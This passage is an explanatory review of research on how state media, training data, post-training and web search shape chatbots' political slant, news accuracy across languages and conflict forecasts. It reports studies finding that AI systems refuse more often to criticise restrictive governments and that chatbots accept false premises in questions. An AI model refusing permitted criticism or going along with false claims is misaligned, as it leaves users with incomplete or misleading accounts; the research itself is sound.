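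The text matching, by contrast, may count too many documents, because some may share a stock phrase or a quotation with state media without repeating its account of events.

The researchers also checked whether commercial models had been trained on this material. They took the 1,000 most repeated 20-word strings from the overlapping documents and gave models the first half of each. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet completed roughly 3% to 5% of them almost exactly, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web text. Messing found much higher rates in newer models. Memorised phrases are good evidence that a model was trained on the text or copies of it, but they don't show that the text changed its answers about politics.

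### Training a model on more state news

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes an experiment in which researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from Meta, on three kinds of Chinese text: news that follows government scripts, other news from state-controlled outlets, and general web pages from CulturaX. A judge compared each further-trained model's answers with those of a baseline that had received no extra text, and a score of 50% meant no difference.

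After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more pro-government answer about 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China. The baseline model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted documents, the model answered that China was a democracy and described its socialist system as a form of people's democracy.

The general web pages also made the model more favourable to the government, so the rise from 50% to 80% overstates the effect of the scripted news. It is fairer to compare the three kinds of text. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general pages. This ordering is the study's best causal evidence, because the extra text in the three versions differed in content but not in language.

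The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers warn in Good Authority that documents added late in training tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Llama 2 was also trained mostly on English, so a few thousand Chinese documents may have influenced it more than they would a model already trained on hundreds of millions. Censors also prevent people from writing things, and a model can't learn about a corruption case that no newspaper dared to report. The experiment only added text, so it did not test the effect of these omissions.

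Training on Chinese state news also changed answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. If state media alone were responsible for a slant, a commercial model's answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, and they were. Nine human raters, who did not know which answer was which, found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The researchers also took 822 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and translated them into English. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable to China's government in Chinese nearly 75% of the time, and GPT-4o's about 68%.

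Nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment with Arabic, Amharic or Urdu. The same mechanism should work there, but it wouldn't always favour the local government. Arabic state media belong to several rival governments. Most Hausa state-media text probably comes from foreign broadcasters, so adding more of it might make a model's answers more critical of the Nigerian government. Sindhi has so little state-media text that state outlets are unlikely to be the source of a model's answers about a canal at Kot Sarang, unless copies of that text are common.

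### Governments that publish in English

State media can also affect answers in English, since many governments publish in English for readers abroad. Li and colleagues compared articles from Russian and Ukrainian state outlets. A Russian outlet wrote that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". The collection had 215,984 English articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 50 to 1. In the two countries' own languages, the Russian outlets also had more articles, but less than twice as many.

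Chupilkin found that this imbalance has not made models pro-Russian in English. State media make up so little of English web text that private newspapers and other pages probably outweigh them.

State media have more influence when a system retrieves their articles. Li and colleagues tested this with BorderLines, the set of questions about disputed territories. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) answered after reading state-media articles similar in content to the question. The researchers varied whether the articles came from a country's English or domestic-language output, and whether they came only from the country whose language the question was in or from every country claiming the territory.

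They measured the slant as a relative gap:

$$\Delta=\frac{A_{\text{controller}}-A_{\text{rivals}}}{A_{\text{rivals}}}$$

The gap is the percentage difference between how often a model names the country that controls a territory when asked in that country's language and how often it does so when asked in its rivals' languages. The gap was widest when a model was given only one country's articles and those articles were in English. For Llama and Command-R it exceeded 100%, so a model that named the controlling country 35% of the time in the rivals' languages would name it more than 70% of the time in the controlling country's language.

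The researchers chose which documents each model was given, so their results are causal evidence about retrieval, but not about training. Li and colleagues left open why the English articles had more effect. Governments may argue their claims more forcefully when writing for foreigners, or models may be more likely to adopt a position when it is presented in English.

Li and colleagues found that giving a model articles from every claimant made its answers more consistent across languages and narrowed the gap, whichever model or type of article they used. It also produced the lowest agreement with the answer key, which they treat as a loss of factual accuracy. But the key comes from Wikipedia, so it is unsurprising that retrieving Wikipedia articles raised the score in seven of eight settings.

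The collection also contains little from India's state media, so a model answering about Kashmir would have had few Indian articles to retrieve.

The English articles about the Gulf that a chatbot draws on may therefore give the Emirati or Qatari government's preferred version of events. A user who sees that version in the chatbot's answer could easily mistake it for the view of the Western press.

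### American and Chinese models

If developers were the main source of slant, models from different countries should disagree even when asked in the same language. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested this on 60 political issues, 30 about the United States and 30 about China, taken from about 13,400 Chinese and American news articles. The researchers put each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as one for a letter to one's boss, each written in three framings and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified the stance of each response.

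Adding together the responses that were mostly or entirely critical gives these percentages:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33.4 | 17.9 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 39.7 | 32.6 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 27.1 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 30.4 |

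In English, DeepSeek wrote about China as critically as GPT-4o-mini did. Any steps its Chinese developer took had not removed the critical account from the model's English output.

On the American issues, however, switching to Chinese made the two Chinese models much more critical and the two American models slightly less critical. If Chinese web text alone produced the criticism, the American models should have moved in the same direction, unless they were trained on much less of it. But this set of issues is a poor measure of attitudes to the United States, because it includes topics such as China's panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, where a favourable response isn't pro-American.

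To compare the effects of language and origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of responses in each category of stance, and *M* is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Changing the language while keeping the models' origin the same gave an average score of 0.0663, where 0 means identical distributions. Changing the origin while keeping the language the same gave 0.0559. The difference is statistically significant but small. Language mattered more for many of the Chinese issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while origin mattered more for most of the American ones.

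Even if a developer's region clearly affected a model's slant, that wouldn't show that post-training was the cause. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that region affects a developer's choice of training data, languages and moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate the effects of each. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up a larger share of its training data.

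A government can influence a model through the company that trains it, as well as through the news in its training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

A newer DeepSeek model's slant may come from its developer's choices of data or post-training. Messing had judges compare nine current models' answers about China, separately in English and in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both. Spot checks of its English answers found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The other eight models were presumably trained on much of the same English web text, so that text is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's model ranked first.

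### Post-training and the refusal to criticise

Bladon and Bent's finding that preferences between countries mostly appear after post-training can be true alongside the Llama experiment, in which pretraining text alone moved the answers. The experiment shows that a high concentration of one government's news can shift a model, but not that ordinary news, mixed in with billions of other pages, is the source of most of a finished model's preferences. Li and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which a small amount of ideologically slanted post-training data shifted a model's positions, even on topics the data didn't cover. A developer could therefore change how a model writes about Pakistan without using any examples about Pakistan.

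Refusals are probably the clearest sign of post-training, because journalists almost never write that they won't discuss a president. Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov't curbs on online speech* covers a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The study found that major AI systems, including American ones, were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders or governments. A simple pro-Western bias would produce the opposite pattern. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the findings and got no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, so the reason for the refusals is unclear.

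The models may be copying a critical free press. Newspapers in democracies attack their own leaders every day, which gives a model plenty of criticism to repeat. Israel's prime minister faces hostile coverage at home in both Hebrew and English, while Eritrea has had no private press since 2001. A model trained on such text would produce detailed criticism of Israel's leader and only vague criticism of Eritrea's. The 37-country audit offers some support, since local-language answers in the freest countries were sometimes slightly less favourable than the English ones.

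But a shortage of criticism should lead to vague answers rather than refusals, and English text contains plenty of criticism of the best-known autocrats. In the same audit, models were harsher in English than in the local language about governments that control their media, so they had evidently learned to criticise those governments.

The other explanation is that the models have a political preference, or at least a trained caution that amounts to one. Developers may worry about laws against insulting a ruler, or a general rule about sensitive subjects may happen to apply more often to questions about autocrats. Either could happen without anyone at the company favoring autocrats. This explanation accounts better for refusals, but less well for differences in tone between the answers that models do give.

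Researchers could distinguish a model's preference from copied press coverage by asking about invented leaders. They would give the model the same record of arrests and missing public funds for a prime minister in an invented democracy and for a president in an invented autocracy. Neither leader has any press coverage to copy, so if the model criticised one more readily, that would show a preference. Running the test before and after post-training would help show where the preference came from.

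In Alali and colleagues' test, the models supported the Palestinians, contrary to American government policy for most of the conflict. This also counts against the idea that models favour the West. But Western newspapers disagree with one another about the conflict, so the result is stronger evidence against models following Western governments than against their following the Western press.

### Nobody has varied Western coverage

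None of these experiments varied how much Western news about a region a model was given. The Llama experiment varied Chinese text, and the retrieval experiment varied state media. The nearest work may be the research on partisan text that Li and colleagues cite, in which models took on the political leanings of their training data. That research mostly concerns domestic politics in the United States and Europe. There is therefore no direct causal evidence that Western coverage gives models their slant on South Asia, Africa or the Middle East.

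A suitable experiment would not need a frontier model. Researchers could collect foreign agency reports and local Sindhi reports on the same 500 events in Pakistan, translate each set into the other language, and continue training four copies of an open model:

| | In English | In Sindhi |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign agency reports | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
| Local newspaper reports | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |

They would then ask every copy who or what caused each event. If copies 1 and 2 gave high water as the cause and copies 3 and 4 gave the landowner, the difference would come from the source of the reporting. If the answers instead differed between English and Sindhi, the difference would come from the language. They would also need a fifth copy, trained on general text, as a control, because training on ordinary Chinese web pages also shifted Llama's answers. A stronger version of the experiment would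 train small models from scratch without the agency reports, because the text a model is trained on last has extra influence.

Testing this for retrieval would take even fewer resources, because researchers could reuse Li and colleagues' method and replace the state-media articles with reports from AFP, AP and Reuters.

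## What live web search changes

A chatbot that can search the web can read a report about a flood on the morning it is published, so the months between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release matter much less. But the chatbot depends on the pages the search returns, and English pages can displace local reports at several points in that process.

### From the question to the answer

The chatbot first rewrites the question as search queries, which need not be in the user's language. *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, by Peec AI, a company that sells data on AI search, covers more than 20 million ChatGPT queries and reports that ChatGPT starts in the user's language and then switches to English. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*, 43% of the queries were in English, and nearly 78% of the runs with a non-English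 prompt included at least one English query. Peec AI's example is a German question about the best software companies, for which English pages may well be the best source. ChatGPT might switch to English less often when the question is about a news event such as a flood.

A search engine then ranks pages against each query. The older method counts shared words, and an English query shares almost none with a report in Sindhi. A newer method uses an embedding model, which turns the query and each document into long lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

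$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Texts with similar meanings should score highly whatever their languages, but in practice a shared language raises the score too.

The chatbot then chooses among the results, though it may not be able to open pages whose publishers block AI crawlers. If the pages it reads give different causes for a canal bursting, it has to pick one, report more than one or leave the cause out.

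### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues tested this whole process on six chatbots from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day they took the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: the English one for the US and Canada, the French one for Africa, and the Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in the service's own language and with five possible answers. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. This produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The percentages of correct answers for four of the services were:

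| Chatbot | US and Canada | Africa (French) | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 |

Russian and Turkish averaged about 90%. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, and the weaker chatbots tended to fall furthest behind.

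The small gaps for Arabic and French suggest that asking in a language other than English doesn't generally lower accuracy. With 350 questions per service, a difference of two points could easily be chance, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 both did slightly better on Arabic news than on American news. But French and Arabic have large, well-indexed news sites, so these results may not hold for Hausa or Amharic.

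At least for GPT-5, the gap between Hindi and American news appeared only with search on, so memory doesn't seem to be the problem in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues also ran the questions with search switched off. From their figures, GPT-5 would have scored about 60% on the Hindi questions and 58% on the American ones. Random guessing would score 20%, and a model can often rule out some of the options. Search added 31 points for American news but only 15 for Hindi news.

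### Source substitution

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight types by majority vote. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details, which Suzgun and colleagues call source divergence. Retrieval failures, then, accounted for over 70% of the errors. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the cases, so the split between types is approximate.

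Source substitution is a kind of source divergence in which the page with different details is in English. The researchers' main example is a Hindi question about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article said 7%, while English-language maritime reports say 10% to 12%. GPT-5 answered 10%.

This answer was wrong only in that it didn't match the BBC's. The two figures may cover different years or different groups of sailors, and the question didn't specify either. The page that GPT-5 cited came from Sagar Sandesh, a site with an Indian web address, so the example doesn't show a Western source displacing an Indian one.

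In another example, BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during a flood. When asked in Arabic, GPT-5 found the number 50,000 on a Ukrainian site and chose 10,000 because 50,000 wasn't one of the options. The 50,000 may have been an early count that later reports raised. If so, a chatbot searching live can still give an outdated answer.

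Grok 4's error in French is less convincing as evidence against English sources. The question asked for the size of a Florida land grant that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a formerly enslaved Senegalese woman, administered from 1813. BBC Afrique gave 2.02 hectares, while Grok 4 used no French sources and answered 141 hectares. But its answer also mentioned an initial grant of 5 acres in 1813, which is 2.02 hectares, so it had found the BBC's figure in English and gave the size of a later grant instead.

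Source divergence also happens when everything is in English. When asked how many people had watched the Super Bowl half-time show, Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, while the BBC's figure was 125 million. The published rates imply that source divergence accounted for about 28% of errors across the English, Arabic, Russian and Turkish services combined, compared with 38.5% for Hindi and 39.5% for French.

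Source divergence accounts for about 8% of all answers in Hindi and just under 3% in those four services. The difference of about five points is roughly half of the Hindi gap. Source substitution could explain at most that half, because source divergence also includes pages in the right language that cover the wrong year or group.

### Why Hindi and not Arabic

The citations offer some evidence of an English bias. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia most often (3.1% of citations), followed by the Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%). Of these, only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi.

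But 3.1% is a small share, and Wikipedia puts every topic on one site while Hindi news is spread over many. The two English-language Indian outlets together had more citations than Wikipedia, so Indian newsrooms supplied much of the English material that reached Hindi users. The chatbots also relied on English sources for Russian questions. English Wikipedia and the Guardian together supplied 5.4% of the citations for those questions, compared with 2.2% for the most cited Russian-language outlet, yet accuracy in Russian was 89.9%. English sources evidently do little harm when they report the same details as the local ones.

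Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines may index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly, or may fail to match Indian names across scripts. Several features of the test could also have widened the gap:

- BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots do worse on those topics everywhere. Comparing the same topics narrowed the gap but did not close it.
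- All the requests came from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location. Someone in Kanpur might get more Hindi pages.
- The BBC restricts AI crawlers. Claude never cited it and GPT-5 almost never did, while Grok cited it in 28.5% of its answers. Chatbots that can't open a BBC article have to find its details elsewhere, which is probably easier for American news than for an accident in an Indian village.

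Blocking can't be the whole explanation, because Grok also did worst in Hindi. It could use BBC pages but seldom found the Hindi ones, citing the BBC about twice a day for Hindi questions and eight or nine times a day for each of the other services.

The multiple-choice format makes all the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. On one day in April, the researchers asked 150 questions both with and without the five options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the options were removed. GPT-5's accuracy on the Arabic questions fell by 32 points. That figure comes from only 25 questions, but it suggests that the small Arabic gap might be larger for people who ask questions without answer options.

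Using the BBC also makes the test easier for the models, because it is prominent and well indexed and the questions came from each service's top stories. Those stories might never include the flood at Kot Sarang.

### Domestic news in Latin America

Kerche and colleagues studied where the sources come from, not whether the answers are right. They took 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries from GDELT, dated April 29 to May 29, 2025, and wrote one question about each. They sent the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models with search (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar), making 49,207 requests in total. They varied the language and location to imitate four kinds of user: a local, a tourist asking in English, an emigrant in the United States asking in the country's language, and an American asking in English.

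On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned to local users were domestic. The share was lower for the language models, by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity). GPT-4o mini's share was not significantly lower than that of Google, which returned the least domestic news of the three search engines. For the other three kinds of user, the models returned more domestic news than the search engines in some cases and less in others.

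Most of the foreign share came from the search results, where outlets from abroad made up nearly 59% of the news. The chatbots added up to 12 percentage points. A chatbot can only select local reports that are online, and countries with more registered websites generally had a higher domestic share. Only Brazil and Argentina averaged a domestic share above 50% on every system.

The researchers also measured whether a system keeps returning to the same outlets. For two responses with sets of news outlets *A* and *B*, they calculated an overlap. They averaged it over every pair of responses and took the inverse as the effective number of outlets, *N*:

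$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|\times|B|},\qquad N=\frac{1}{\text{average overlap}}$$

If two responses have two outlets each and share one, their overlap is 1/4, which gives an effective number of 4 outlets. When users asked about one country in English, every language model drew on fewer effective outlets than the search engines did. In the local language, Grok drew on more than the search engines, while GPT-4o mini and Perplexity drew on fewer.

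This is only a partial test of whether English displaces local news. An outlet in Madrid counts as foreign to Peru even though it publishes in Spanish, so other Spanish-language news may have replaced the missing domestic news. The questions about Haiti were in French, although most Haitians speak Haitian Creole. The models were also small or old, and the test excluded the most obscure events by using only those with at least five mentions in GDELT. Nobody appears to have repeated the method in Pakistan or Kenya, although it would be cheap to do so.

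### When documents disagree

Controlled experiments mostly find that chatbots do not favor English documents over Hindi ones when given both. For *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) wrote 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic about an invented festival and an invented war, so that no model could already know the answers. Some of the documents contradicted one another.

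Embedding models first ranked the documents for questions in each language. Of the top ten documents, 68% were in the language of the question, compared with about 20% expected if language had made no difference.

They then gave documents directly to language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. About 42% of answers drew on the document in the question's language, about 30% drew on the one in another language, and fewer than 9% combined the two. The preference was strongest for broad requests, such as "tell me everything about the festival" (57% against 25%). It disappeared when only one document contained the requested fact.

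When neither document was in the language of the question, the models tended to favour languages with more text. They drew on English documents 49% of the time, German 44%, Chinese 42%, Hindi 41% and Arabic 40%. The embedding models showed no consistent order. After the question's own language, some ranked Arabic highest and others English.

Sharma and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the Hindi citations, since a preference for the question's language should favour Hindi reports when the question is in Hindi. The most likely explanation is that the model often never receives the Hindi report. And once a chatbot has rewritten a Hindi question as an English query, the same preference favours English pages.

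In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models with facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model an English article and its counterpart in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and tested facts more recent than the model's training data. When the English article merely lacked the fact, five larger models, including GPT-5.5, answered correctly about as often in English as in the other language, while three small open models did so 12 to 18 points less often in English.

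In the other condition, the researchers planted a contradictory version of the fact in the English article. All eight models tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question. They gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in the other language than when asked in English. Swapping the two versions reversed the pattern, so the models weren't simply choosing the true version.

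Both conditions could apply to the Kot Sarang flood. If the agency story only omits the landowner, a current chatbot given both reports would probably name him even when asked in English. If the agency blames high water, the chatbot's answers might attribute the flood to high water in English and to the landowner in Sindhi.

Ki and colleagues also tried to reduce the preference in the three small models. Switching off eight attention heads, small components that pass information between words, narrowed the gap by about 5 points on average. A little extra training nearly closed it, from 63 points to 1.5 for Llama 3.1. But that training requires examples where someone already knows which version is right. It also teaches a model to pick one version, when someone asking about a disputed flood might be better served by hearing that the reports disagree.

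### Searching in the local language

An obvious remedy is to make the chatbot search in Hindi or Sindhi. To test this directly, researchers would ask the same news questions several times and change only the search language, preferably using a server in the country concerned. None of the studies here has done this for news, but several have run similar tests.

*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 puzzles that required searching in at least two languages. The clues to one puzzle, whose answer was the town of Čelinac, led to a church named only in French sources and a person named only in Serbian ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7% of the puzzles, and the worst solved 33.8%.

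The researchers put each puzzle in English, in Chinese and in a language relevant to one of the clues. Using the relevant language improved accuracy only slightly on average. Of the errors the researchers could classify when puzzles were in that language, 13.5% came from models stopping after covering only some of the languages they needed, compared with 51% for English. But 34% came from models searching in languages that didn't help at all, compared with 14% for English.

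Only 5.8% of the errors came from sticking to English or the language of the puzzle. That is encouraging, but the models had up to six hours for each puzzle, much longer than a chatbot normally spends on a question about the news. The puzzles also couldn't be completed from English pages, so an unfinished answer showed that more searching was needed. The agency story about Kot Sarang, by contrast, looks like a complete answer, so a chatbot has little reason to search in Sindhi as well.

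Search agents have trouble mainly with finding the right page, but also with using pages in other languages. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested agents on English questions, with the supporting documents either in English or translated into other languages. Giving the agents the documents they needed raised accuracy by more than 55 points with English documents and by about 65 to 75 points with translated ones. Even then, the agents did worse with the translated documents.

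Search also helps less with obscure local facts. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages and found that retrieval brought only limited and uneven gains. The languages didn't include Hindi, Arabic or Swahili.

In smaller languages, a local search may return very little. *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted the sources that AI products gave when asked three mental health questions in seven languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a Ghanaian language, and gave none in a third of its Twi answers. Google's AI Overview gave none in 30% of its Hindi answers. But Perplexity gave about 9 to 10 sources in every language, so the shortage must come partly from the products themselves.

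Users can steer the search only if they know what to ask for. OpenAI recommends asking ChatGPT to search again with a specific source, date or location, which would help someone who knows which Sindhi papers covered the flood. A person who has read only the agency story is more likely to ask why slow relief led to unrest, and chatbots often accept what a question assumes. When Suzgun and colleagues put false details into questions about American news, GPT-5 accepted them 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was the best at spotting them, accepted them 20% of the time.

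## Forecasting conflict and politics by region

A reader of the agency story about Kot Sarang might ask a chatbot whether the protests will spread to Karachi. The chatbot can't look up the answer yet, so it has to infer it from its training and whatever news it can find. If neither includes much about Sindh, its forecasts could be less accurate for Sindh than for Bavaria.

Overall, the best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares current AI systems with human forecasts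 from 2024. A more recent comparison gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

No major benchmark appears to report accuracy by region or by the language of the news behind a question. ForecastBench divides its questions into those taken from forecasting platforms and those generated from databases. Metaculus, which runs FutureEval, breaks down its spring results by question format, such as yes/no or numeric. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) sorts 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket by topic, timing and prominence. *SocietyBench* (2026) comes closest to a breakdown by language because it presents its questions in both Chinese and English,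 but its main results average the two.

Parity on average could easily hide a regional gap, because the questions lean towards the United States. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the main platforms all have too many questions about American politics. Metaculus gives two questions as typical, one about Tesla's deliveries and the other about a stock market filing by OpenAI. ForecastBench does draw some questions from ACLED, so it could probably publish conflict scores by country.

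### Two ways to score a forecast

Most of these tests use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the protests spread, and they do. That forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The model also gives a 20% chance that the provincial government falls. That doesn't happen, so the forecast scores 0.04. The model's Brier score is the average of the two, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

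Brier scores are hard to compare across regions because it is easier to score well when events are rare. If 15% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always answers 15% scores about 0.13 (lower is better). If only 2% happen, always answering 2% scores about 0.02. A model could therefore score far better on Poland than on Burkina Faso without any skill at forecasting events in either country.

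Tests that demand a yes or a no often use the F1 score instead. It combines precision, the share of warnings that were right, with recall, the share of actual events that the forecaster warned about:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If violence escalates in 5 of 20 months, a forecaster who warns in 6 months and is right in 3 has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 score of 0.55. One who warns every month has a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.4. One who never warns has an F1 score of 0. A forecaster who knows nothing about the news therefore scores much higher by always warning than by never warning.

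### Twenty-two countries, one name and one date

Nemkova ran the only test here that compares forecasts with news coverage country by country. The data contain 74 monthly cases for each of 22 countries, 1,628 in all. The question in each case was whether deaths from armed conflict, as recorded by ACLED, would exceed 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. Nemkova used the earliest 60% of the months to fit a statistical baseline and held out the other 660 cases, 30 per country, for testing. Deaths passed the threshold in 132 of them.

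Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, first answered with only the country's name and the forecast period to go on. Nemkova grouped the countries by attention ratio, the number of articles per recorded conflict event:

- seven under-covered countries had a ratio of 2 or less, with 210 held-out cases and 53 escalations;
- eleven countries in the middle had 330 cases and 74 escalations;
- four over-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland) had ratios above 10, with 120 cases and 5 escalations.

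Llama predicted escalation in all 210 under-covered cases. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 over-covered cases, so it missed all five escalations, one in Israel and four in Iran.

The statistical baseline was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of numbers into a probability. It didn't know which country it was looking at. It used eleven features of the latest 30 days of violence, including total deaths, the number of events, the deadliest event and whether the trend was rising. Nemkova also tried two simple rules: always warn, and warn if deaths in the last fortnight were more than 1.3 times those in the fortnight before. These are the F1 scores, with the overall score for the fortnight rule worked out from its published precision and recall:

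| Forecaster | Under-covered | Middle | Over-covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Fortnight rule | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.306 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

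Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and that people in neglected wars get a different kind of AI from everyone else. The first conclusion is fairly well supported, but the second isn't.

### Myanmar and Israel got the same answer

The precision and recall Nemkova reports for each country are enough to calculate how often each model warned. Llama warned every month for thirteen of the 22 countries and never for five, so its answer varied in only four. GPT-4o gave the same answer every month for fourteen. For most countries, both models were therefore categorising the country as a whole instead of forecasting each month.

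But Llama's thirteen countries include both Israel and Myanmar, which are at opposite ends of the attention ranking, as well as Ukraine, which has the most articles. Llama issued no warnings for Lebanon, where deaths passed the threshold in 8 of 30 months, or for Colombia, Mexico, Belarus or Poland. With the odd exception of Lebanon, the split seems to follow countries' reputations for war and to have little to do with coverage.

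The attention ratio also tends to be high where there is little fighting, so any model that warned only about violent countries would appear to treat neglected countries differently. The over-covered group worsens this problem because half of it is Belarus and Poland, which had no escalations. The group's F1 scores are based on five events.

A fixed answer was also a reasonable response to the question. Both models' training data ends in late 2023, while the held-out months run from about September 2023 to February 2026, so about 26 of the 30 fall after the training data ends. Given only "South Sudan" and a month in 2025, an expert who had seen no news since late 2023 would have no reason to answer differently for March and April. The expert could say "about 30%", but the test required a yes or a no. Nemkova also ran the models on the earlier months, but did not compare results from before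 and after each model's cutoff, which would have shown whether the models did any better on months their training data might cover.

A forecaster who always warned in the twelve countries that turned out to have the most escalations, and nowhere else, would score 0.42, slightly above the regression's 0.40. Nobody could have picked those twelve perfectly in advance, but the example shows that fixed answers can match the regression, so the gap between Llama and the regression doesn't prove that sorting countries into categories cannot work.

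Nemkova argues that neglected wars are not simply harder to predict, because a regression using the same ACLED data scored 0.400 on the under-covered countries, about the same as elsewhere. That score is weak evidence of a signal in the data, since warning in every case would score 0.403. The published rates imply that the regression warned in about 117 of the 210 under-covered cases and was right 34 times. Random warnings would have been right about 30 times, and chance could plausibly account for the difference. In the middle group, the regression was right 39 times, compared with 26 for random warnings, which is much better evidence of a signal. The test therefore shows that recent violence helps predict escalation, but only weakly, if at all, in the under-covered countries.

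GPT-4o did slightly worse than random there, with 32 correct warnings out of about 145 where chance would give 37.

### What the event counts left out

Giving the models recent information made their forecasts worse. When Nemkova added the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months to the prompt, the overall F1 score fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. Nemkova infers from this that the bottleneck is how the models interpret the data.

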